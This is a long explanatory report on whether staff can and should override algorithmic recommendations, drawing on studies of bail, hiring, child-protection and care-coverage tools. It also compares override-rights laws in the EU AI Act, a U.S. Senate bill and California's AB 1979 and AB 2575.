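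Asking for reasons is a gentler way to discourage exceptions. If a nursing home nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, a naviHealth training document told coordinators to point out that the software had already compared the patient with similar people around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

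Asking how a patient differs from the comparison group is reasonable, because a nurse who has to answer may look at the patient again, and a good answer gives a reviewer something to check. But the question is hard to answer without knowing who is in the group, and naviHealth declined to say much about that. As with the malpractice insurer's advice to nurses, only the person who disagrees has to give reasons.

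Coordinators faced similar questions from their own supervisors. If a patient appealed a denial, which usually added several days to the stay, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often and asked whether she was finding out why. Lynch replied that many didn't feel safe going home.

In 2014, Poland's job centers began using a computerized questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Counselors could change a profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Critics of the scheme, which Poland abolished in 2019, suggested that counselors rarely made changes because they had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction or thought the software was objective.

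An override rate below 1 percent doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the counselors agreed with the profiles. If the questionnaire misplaced one person in ten, and counselors noticed and corrected half of those mistakes, they would have changed 5 percent of profiles. The lower rate could mean that mistakes were rare, that counselors seldom noticed them, or that they noticed them and let them stand. Counselors who wanted a different result could also have adjusted the answers before the computer scored them, which would not have counted as an override.

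### Not knowing how the score works

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people about an algorithm that an American county uses to decide who gets scarce housing. Twelve were or had been homeless, five worked for charities, and four were county workers who ran the algorithm daily.

The algorithm uses a person's records from the county's databases to predict three things that might happen within a year if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, and a jail booking. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the waiting lists the person can join.

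County workers have two official options when they think a score is wrong. They can run an alternative assessment, based on the person's own answers to a questionnaire, or in rare cases file a request for priority. But one worker who disagreed with a score saw the alternative assessment as the only option, "and we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker had filed a request for priority for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. She said she had to work very hard to get him any services.

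The workers also did not know how the algorithm weighed the information in the records. One said that its developers had told her supervisor "don't ask what's in the sausage". So the workers formed their own theories about where it went wrong. For instance, they suspected that it underrated people who had stopped going to the emergency room. One worker described someone who used to go every week but had since moved into a tent and was probably in worse health.

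An explanation of the algorithm might have helped the workers to argue. Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to show participants how it worked, and one county worker said afterwards that she could now be more open with clients about their scores. She was not talking about challenging the scores, though, and the researchers did not check whether she went on to override more of them.

Four workers from a single outreach team can't show how common this is, even within the county. Their supervisor forwarded the invitation to take part, which may have made some of them more careful about what they said. Still, the county's written policy lists both workarounds, so anyone who read only the policy would think staff were free to use them.

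### How much depends on the manager

Managers can make an algorithm's recommendations more binding on staff without changing the algorithm. Several former naviHealth employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how managers applied it after UnitedHealth's Optum division took over in 2020. One said the predicted date had been a guide and then became "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". Internal documents confirm that the targets tightened after 2022, though former employees with grievances may remember the earlier years too fondly.

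Even in Amazon's closely measured warehouses, people have to interpret the numbers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research with warehouse workers, including 16 interviews. Scanners and barcodes track how fast each person works, but the system's records don't always match the work people have done, and someone then has to sort out the difference.

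This gives a manager some power over what the measurement means. If, hypothetically, a worker's rate falls because she spent twenty minutes clearing up a spill, one manager may correct the record while another lets it count against her. Cheon and Erickson conclude that such tools are "always situationally enacted", meaning that their effects depend on how people use them in a particular place. They also cite Kusk and Bossen, who describe a softer form of control in food delivery as "lenient algorithmic management".

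Workers also adapt, often without confronting anyone. The warehouse workers had what they called "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system. Cheon and Erickson compare these to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory, where workers raced to beat their quotas. Winning relieved their boredom and gave them some satisfaction, but it also raised the company's output. Such a trick can get a worker what she wants today while the system still appears to work. The Polish counselor who adjusts the answers to get a better profile would be doing something similar, because no manager would hear of the fault and the next counselor would face it too.

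### The case for limits

Managers have good reasons to limit the exceptions staff can make. Konjen notes that one of the main attractions of algorithmic management is the promise of consistency. Without limits, two people with the same needs may get different treatment because one had a more sympathetic caseworker or a more persistent doctor. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, told STAT that he often talked naviHealth's physicians into approving care, and credited his many years of fighting such denials. Patients whose doctors had less practice at arguing would presumably have gone without that care.

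Cost is a fair consideration too. Nursing homes made large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, and many experts think some of those patients would have been better off at home. An insurer that approved every extension a coordinator asked for would pay for some care that patients didn't need.

The argument for consistency is stronger when an exception for one person disadvantages another. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, the available housing could serve fewer than half of the homeless people. A worker who moves one client up the list makes someone else wait longer, and that person may have nobody to speak for them. The alternative assessment also had weaknesses. "I'm a really good test taker," said one participant. "That's how I got in." The county had moved away from an earlier version of the questionnaire partly because officials worried that its questions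 about subjects such as trading sex for money produced unreliable answers and could retraumatize people.

But treating everyone according to the same score is fair only if the score is about equally accurate for everyone. Several participants pointed out that people who avoid hospitals because of past mistreatment leave few records, and so may look less vulnerable than they are. If staff can't correct for this, the algorithm will make the same mistake about all of these people, while an inconsistent caseworker would get some of them right. Whether staff improve on the scores they override is a separate question with its own evidence.

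Consistency also doesn't explain why naviHealth's target limited only longer stays. As STAT describes the calculation, a coordinator whose patients stayed 101 days instead of 100 was at the limit, but one whose patients stayed 90 had met the goal. A company that mainly wanted similar patients to get similar care would worry about deviations in either direction. The Allegheny rule is also one-sided, since screeners need a supervisor to dismiss a very high score, but the county can argue that missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation. NaviHealth's target favoured shorter stays, which saved its client insurers money and left patients with the risk of going home too soon.

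## Whether overrides improve decisions

Limits on overrides protect people if staff mostly overrule correct recommendations, but harm them if staff mostly catch mistakes. Plans for human oversight tend to assume that staff catch mistakes. Researchers have tested this on real decisions about bail, hiring, parole and child protection, and the results vary widely by setting.

### The outcome nobody sees

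Judging whether an override improved a decision requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation. Usually only the first is visible. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Similarly, if a manager rejects an applicant whom an algorithm recommended, nobody learns how well the applicant would have done the job.

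Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss a court date or get arrested again. A stricter judge would see fewer problems even if she were no better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, so the fair comparison is with the 80 defendants the algorithm rates as safest. The judge releases 70 of those 80, and nine of the 12 problems come from that group. The other ten are in jail, so we don't know how many of them would have caused problems if released. The algorithm's total could have been anywhere from nine to 19, which means the judge may have done worse than the algorithm or much better.

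Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used other judges' decisions to estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. In the large mid-Atlantic city they studied, judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their results show how often such defendants commit misconduct when free. Where no judge was that lenient, the economists plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share of defendants the judge released, and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everybody.

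### Overrides that made decisions worse

In a 2023 working paper covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same number of people. They estimate that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

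In the working paper, Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than chance. If a judge drew lots to decide whom to jail, the people released would misbehave about as often as defendants in general, a rate the researchers estimate at 14.7 percent. Among the people the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9 percent. The 69 percent estimate is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 97 percent.

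Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for new violent crimes, which addresses the objection that the judges may have cared more about preventing violence than about missed court dates. The results were also similar when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Local law required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes bail decisions unusually easy to score. A sentencing judge or a doctor has several legitimate aims, so an override that looks like an error on one measure may serve another aim.

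The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

Hiring managers did not do well either. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for a simple service job similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 managers could consider the rating or ignore it. The median worker stayed only 99 days, including weeks of paid training, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay longer. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about a quarter.

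Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager passed over an applicant for one with a worse rating, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. For example, a manager who hires eight greens and two yellows (the worse rating) from a pool of 20 of each has passed over 12 greens for each yellow hired. That makes 24 exceptions out of a possible 200, a rate of 12 percent.

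Managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate was associated with job tenures about 6 percent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. By the paper's estimate, a company staffed by managers who rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15 percent longer than one staffed by managers who often did (the 90th).

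The data behind this comparison show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would look as if she had overruled the test. The result held in pools with enough green applicants to fill every job, where this is less likely to have happened.

Hoffman and colleagues could also observe a few of the missing outcomes, because some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired in a later month. Passed-over greens and yellows stayed roughly 14 and 12 percent longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4 percent and could be chance. At the six companies that measured output, the managers' exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either.

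### Overrides that caught mistakes

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, which gave its child abuse call screeners a risk score in 2016. Soon afterwards, some database queries began wrongly returning zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores, which gave them a standard for judging every decision, including those about families nobody investigated.

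The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores displayed on their screens. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent otherwise. Of the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and 15 percent of the rest. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, the screeners were as likely to order an investigation as when the system had correctly flagged the family.

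Staff were less good at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the families that the system flagged for investigation by default, and still investigated 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, so supervisors may deserve credit for some of the difference.

The screeners did not ignore the score. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the families that it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. Their closer match to the correct score than to the faulty one is weaker evidence, because screeners who ignored the score would also have matched the correct one better by responding to the facts of the case.

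De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. The screeners had also learned the job before there was a score. Someone who had always worked with the score might not have known what to look for.

The screeners in the Allegheny study showed that they could notice when the system was using wrong information, while the judges in the bail study were trying to improve on an algorithm that was working properly. Someone can be good at catching such errors but bad at outpredicting an algorithm, because checking a record is much easier than predicting what a person will do. The correct score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that the screeners protected more children.

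### Race and the Allegheny score

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) concluded in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that child welfare screeners' decisions treated Black and white children less differently than the algorithm alone would have. An article of the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who read parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term from a decade earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The algorithm did not disregard records for such reasons, and old records can count against families who have had more contact with the police.

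A later version of the software-fault study, whose abstract is reproduced in Talking Machines, also found substantially smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced. But it found no change from the years before the tool, so the screeners may only have kept the algorithm from widening disparities. Other research that made comparisons over time found that disparities fell after Allegheny adopted the tool.

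A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, because a screener could narrow it either by sparing families an unnecessary visit or by missing children in danger. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence about what later happened to the children.

### A trial that followed the children

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides that evidence from a trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. For 17 months, chance determined whether the teams deciding which families to investigate could see a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the economists used hospital records to track how the children fared.

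Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate more of the high-scoring ones. They chose better among families with similar scores, and the gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

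The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse would get a low score, although state law required an investigation. Teams seem to have spent more of their discussion on what had changed because the score already covered the history. Their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and the difference between past and present.

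Every team was free to disregard the score, so the trial measured the value of giving people a score, not of letting them overrule it. To assess the value of overrides, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the children would have fared slightly worse than they did with the teams in charge, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tool's designers had also left workers plenty to add, since the tool could not read the caller's allegation, and workers would have less to add to a system that could.

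The teams and the algorithm offset each other's disparities. Without the score, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children. Seeing a low score made teams less likely to investigate Black children, although only about 4 percent of the children were Black. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

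### Information is not enough

Child protection workers had information about the allegation that the software lacked. The bail judges had much less additional information. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, using a report that listed all the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts, such as the detailed charges and whether the defendant was homeless.

Some of those facts were useful, and the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used them well. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

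The hiring managers had interviews and résumés that the test did not use, but they did worse when they relied more on that information. Extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome and the person gives it about the right weight. Some doctors also have trouble using extra information well. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. But they also cite work by Finkelstein and colleagues showing that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines don't fit.

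### Feedback and the direction of error

People can learn what predicts an outcome only if they find out how their decisions turned out. The managers in the hiring study rarely supervised the people they hired, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers who did might have more chances to correct mistaken beliefs. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a jailed one who would have stayed out of trouble. Judges learn from this to be cautious, but they learn very little about which defendants call for caution.

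None of these studies varied how much feedback people got, so the importance of feedback is an inference. The Allegheny screeners may not have needed any to spot a score that clashed with the records in front of them. Outside pressure does not seem to substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendant misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

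Staff can also be good at catching errors in one direction but poor at catching them in the other. The Allegheny screeners were better at noticing danger the score missed than at dismissing false alarms. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing clerical errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient.

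Evidence from parole officers in Georgia seems at first to show that strict overrides work better than lenient ones. An algorithm there recommends how closely officers should supervise each person. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) compared people with scores near the cut-offs between supervision levels, using the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of an override. Closer supervision than the algorithm recommended reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision had no significant effect.

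Of the 8,352 people near the cut-offs, officers supervised 1,254 more strictly than recommended and 941 less strictly. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so to show that the officers had good judgment, the study would need to show that the people they chose for stricter supervision benefited more than others with the same scores would have. The lenient overrides may be the more encouraging result, because they saved officers time without a detectable increase in crime.

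### Whether rank predicts good overrides

Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm, while the call screeners, who have far less status, corrected theirs. The two groups had different tasks and information, and the researchers measured their success differently, so this comparison does not show that junior staff make better overseers.

Comparisons within one job are fairer, but there are few of them. Among the bail judges, neither years of experience, a law degree, nor a past career as a prosecutor predicted who beat the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. But Angelova and colleagues tested eight characteristics, so even if none of them mattered, there was roughly a one in three chance that at least one would look significant. In Colorado, teams led by supervisors had to agree unanimously, so the results cannot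 show whose judgment made the difference.

Experience helped doctors resist wrong advice in most of the experiments with medical images. A radiologist can become skilled at recognising a tumour that is visible on a scan, whereas a bail judge has to predict behaviour and often never learns whether the prediction was right. Seniority may predict good overrides better in some jobs than in others, but nobody has tested this directly.

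How often people overrule the system is not a reliable sign of whether their overrides improve decisions. The better and worse bail judges did so at similar rates and for defendants who looked much the same on paper, so a court administrator who counted overrides could not have told which judges to trust with them. Weitzner suggests that some of the bad overrides may come from judges who want to look skilled, though judges who overestimated themselves could produce the same pattern.

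## Laws that give staff a right to overrule

A legal right to overrule software protects careful and careless staff alike, which makes it hard to write a good law.

A law can let an overseer disregard an AI recommendation, and may also authorize her to replace it with another decision. It can also require training, stop her employer from punishing her, or change who is liable when someone is harmed. The table compares the European Union's AI Act with three American bills: the Right to Override Act in the US Senate, and AB 1979 and AB 2575 in California.

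| | EU AI Act | Right to Override Act | AB 1979 | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but its oversight duties do not apply yet | In committee | Signed | Vetoed |
| Permission | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output | Employers must allow timely overrides | Employers must take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgment | Workers free to use professional judgment, as state policy |
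| Authority | Overseers must have the authority they need | Nothing beyond scope of practice | Nothing beyond scope of practice | Nothing beyond scope of practice |
| Training | Required | Required | None | None |
| Protection from retaliation | Only for reporting breaches of the Act | Yes | None | Yes, if the override was the sole reason |
| Protection from liability | None | Expressly none | None | None for the worker, but others could not escape liability by pointing to her failure to override |

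### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses eligibility for public benefits or sorts emergency patients by urgency.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

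Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Providing an override button is not enough. A benefits office that made a clerk its overseer but punished her for every correction would have trouble arguing that she had the necessary authority. No court has yet decided how much authority is "necessary".

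The bigger gap is that the organisation chooses its own overseers. A hospital could name a senior physician and give the nurse who receives the alert no more say than before. In Henderson, that physician would have had the authority to change the treatment, but Adam Hart, who had seen the catheter, might not have counted as an overseer.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Skitka's experiment with pairs suggests that the second person may add little unless both examine the images carefully.

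Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks Article 26 up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act does not specifically protect an overseer whose manager punishes her for overruling a system, so she would have to rely on her country's employment law.

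None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed above, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Private companies also don't have to meet the duties for systems that were on the market before the deadline, unless the design changes significantly.

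### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. The bill covers software that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output to support health care decisions. It includes simple systems based on clinical guidelines as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a rule-based sepsis alert like Northern Light Health's.

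Employers would need a policy that lets health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. They would have to tell staff about the policy and train them in how the software works, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it. They would also have to set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least every three months to review how the policies were working.

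The bill defines health professionals broadly enough to include home health aides and people who decide on coverage for a health plan, so it would probably protect naviHealth's care coordinators as well as bedside nurses.

The right extends only as far as a person's scope of practice, so Hart still could not have ordered dopamine. The bill also leaves unclear how well it protects nurses who work under standing orders. If a nurse declined to draw blood after an alert, the bill would protect her from punishment for overriding the software, but the hospital could say it was punishing her for disobeying the physicians' order.

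Employers would also have to prohibit the sharing of override data, meaning any record of how often staff follow or depart from the software, if it identifies a professional or covers a group so small that people could work out who was in it. Exceptions cover explaining a decision to a patient and legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law. Employers could still study how well the software performed.

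This would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by how closely they follow the software. But the bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager could look at one nurse's record without passing it on. The bill also has no exception for telling a nurse how her own overrides turned out. A cautious hospital might stop giving that feedback, although staff probably need it to learn which of their overrides help patients.

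The ban on retaliation is the strongest part of the bill. It covers dismissal, worse schedules, lost promotions and poor performance reviews, which would include the lower scores that Pa Vue described at Kaiser. It also covers "any disciplinary action", which was the gap in Hart's protection under Nevada law.

A worker could complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation and ten times as much for repeat violations. As under the federal law that protects airline whistleblowers, the worker would have to show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway.

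Workers could also sue. A court could award up to triple damages, order a temporary return to work while the case continued, and add $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation for an override. Employers could not use an agreement signed in advance to force these claims into arbitration. The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies and training, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents.

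The bill would not protect a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. That seems reasonable, since a patient hurt by a careless decision should be able to seek compensation whether or not a computer disagreed with it. But the bill would therefore remove only some of the consequences that make staff reluctant to overrule an alert.

The Senate sent the bill to its health committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) showed no further action by late August 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

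### California signs one bill and vetoes another

California came closer to protecting staff who override AI recommendations. Its legislature passed two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, and both reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026.

AB 1979 began as the more ambitious rule about AI, but legislators softened it. An early version prohibited using AI to replace the judgment of licensed professionals, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Committee amendments instead prohibited basing a clinical decision solely on the software's output. By July, the bill only required health facilities to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals could still exercise independent judgment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Hospital Association,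 which had opposed the bill unless it was amended, became neutral, according to its tracker entry, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*.

AB 1979, which Newsom signed on September 30, also bars health facilities from letting AI independently perform clinical work that legally requires a license. Existing regulators will enforce the law, and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* notes that licensing boards can seek injunctions.

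 It should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

The Governor of California's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), puts this law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The law protects nurses' judgment too, and a nurses' union sponsored it.

The June version of AB 2575, in LegiScan's *Health care services* (2026), barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on the software's output. Workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. They still had to meet the standard of care and stay within their scope of practice.

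AB 2575 was weaker than the federal bill in one respect. An employer that punished a nurse partly for an override and partly for late paperwork could argue that the override was not the sole reason. But AB 2575 also protected workers who had followed the software, which the federal bill does not.

The other main provision of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The bill would also have barred them from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event so significant that it ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability.

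Suppose a faulty dosing system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it. Under the bill, the developer could not have avoided all liability by arguing that the nurse should have caught the error. It could still have argued that she was partly at fault, and a jury might have reduced its share of the damages. The provision probably mattered most for developers, because a hospital is normally liable for its nurses' negligence.

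Before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement that employers notify staff that they could override the software. Without that notice, the law's protection for overruling an alert does little for a nurse who doesn't know she may do so. The June amendments replaced the requirement with a right to ask for information about each system, such as its known risks and how it produces its output. The final bill's title, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), no longer mentions the part of the state code where those disclosure rules would have gone.

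The bill failed its first vote in the state Senate on August 28, when it won 18 votes to 10, three short of the 21 it needed in the 40-seat chamber, according to LegiScan. Senators agreed to reconsider it, and it passed three days later. Newsom vetoed it on September 30, the same day he signed AB 1979.

According to Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected in his veto message that the retaliation rules would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. By Bihorac's account, Newsom did not discuss the liability provision, so his view of it is unknown.

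California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for and vetoed the other two, both of which would have protected health care workers, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). One of the new laws prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, but it would not help a nurse whose human manager disciplines her for overruling an AI.

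### Would the bill have protected careless overrides?

Nurses who supported AB 2575 argued that they catch errors before those errors reach patients, and that they need protection from employers who would rather they kept quiet. National Nurses United also argued, in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, that the bill would stop developers and employers from scapegoating a health worker who had used a faulty tool.

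The California Hospital Association objected in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* that the bill would have prohibited hospitals from taking action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". Its allies included physicians, health plans and life sciences companies, according to the coalition's June letter, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). In a later letter, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition said that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make care decisions.

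The hospital association's description overstates the bill, at least in its June version. If a nurse dismissed a sepsis alert without looking at the patient, the hospital could have disciplined her for failing to assess him, because the override would not have been the sole reason for the discipline and the bill kept her duty to meet the standard of care.

The hospitals' argument is stronger when the standard of care is in dispute. A nurse might examine a patient, conclude that he does not have sepsis and turn out to be wrong. Her manager may think a careful nurse would have recognised the signs, while she thinks she is being punished for disagreeing with the software. Someone has to decide whether her assessment was reasonable, and the Labor Commissioner is not an obvious choice. The bail judges and hiring managers whose overrides made decisions worse also show why an employer might want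 to intervene before a pattern of bad overrides does serious damage.

That seems a reason to change who decides, rather than to leave nurses unprotected. A nursing board or a panel of clinicians could judge the care, and the Labor Commissioner could then judge why the employer punished the nurse. This would be slower and more expensive, but courts already rely on expert witnesses to settle similar questions in malpractice cases.

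UC Davis says it already disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only when they blatantly depart from standards of care. AB 2575 might have placed little extra burden on a hospital that keeps to such a policy, and it would have given nurses there more reason to trust that the hospital would follow it.

The veto gave hospitals no new powers, although National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that Newsom had given them "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. Nurses kept whatever protection they already had under employment law and union contracts, and AB 1979 gives them another argument. If a hospital routinely punished reasonable overrides, a regulator could conclude that it had not taken reasonable steps to preserve its nurses' judgment. But a fired nurse would still have to persuade a regulator to pursue the hospital, and she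 would have no clear way to get her job back.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm even when well meant. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that staff could use discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

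Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, they defer to bad advice, and their overrides often make decisions worse. He then argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. The agency can point to the person overseeing the system, and when something goes wrong, both the agency and the software's vendor can blame that person.

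Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, used some of the same evidence. The Medical Board's analysis quotes her citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they had help from a systematically biased model. She concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". Yet her law relies heavily on clinicians keeping their independent judgment and requires no evidence that they can use it to catch such errors.

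Green's second argument, though written about government, also applies to hospitals. Under AB 1979, a hospital could buy a poor sepsis model, send staff a memo reminding them to use their own judgment, and say that it had taken reasonable steps. If nurses still felt they had to follow the alerts, as Beebe did, the law would have improved the hospital's legal position more than the nurses'.

Green's evidence does not justify denying staff the right to overrule. Allegheny's call screeners caught many of the errors in their faulty scores. If a rule had forced them to follow the scores, those errors would have affected families.

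Without the right to overrule, Beebe's hospital would still have had its sepsis alert, and she would have had less protection if she refused to follow it. A ban on retaliation can therefore be seen as a protection for workers that does not depend on whether they are better than the algorithm on average. Similarly, laws against punishing people who report safety problems do not require every report to be correct.

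This reply works better for some laws than others. AB 2575 would have addressed Green's worry about blame directly by making it harder for a developer to use a nurse as an excuse. The EU Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to test them and manage their risks, so it does not rely on overseers alone. His criticism applies more to AB 1979, because it requires hospitals to preserve professional judgment but gives staff little help in exercising it.

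Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works, but he does not propose taking people out of decisions. He thinks the public should then be able to review the agency's case and approve or reject it before the agency adopts the system. The EU Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe their plans for human oversight, but it does not have to show that the overseers can catch the system's mistakes.

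## What has helped junior staff challenge decisions

A legal right to overrule software does little for a nurse who feels unable to use it. Long before AI, airlines, hospitals and industrial companies had a similar problem getting junior staff to question their seniors. Of the measures they tried, letting nurses call a specialist team without a doctor's permission has the best evidence from real workplaces. In a randomised trial, it nearly tripled emergency calls. The evidence that any of these measures prevents deaths or accidents is weaker.

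| Intervention | How it works | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crew resource management | Crews practise sharing information and checking each other's actions | How juniors speak and how seniors listen |
| Two-challenge rule | A person objects twice, then takes stronger action | How juniors speak, and whether they need permission for the next step |
| Leader inclusiveness | Senior staff invite and appreciate other people's views | How seniors listen |
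| Rapid response team | A nurse can summon specialists directly | Whether juniors need permission |
| Martha's Rule | Patients, families and staff can request an urgent review by another team | Whether they need permission |
| Authority to stop work | Any worker may halt a job that seems unsafe | Whether juniors need permission |

### Crew resource management

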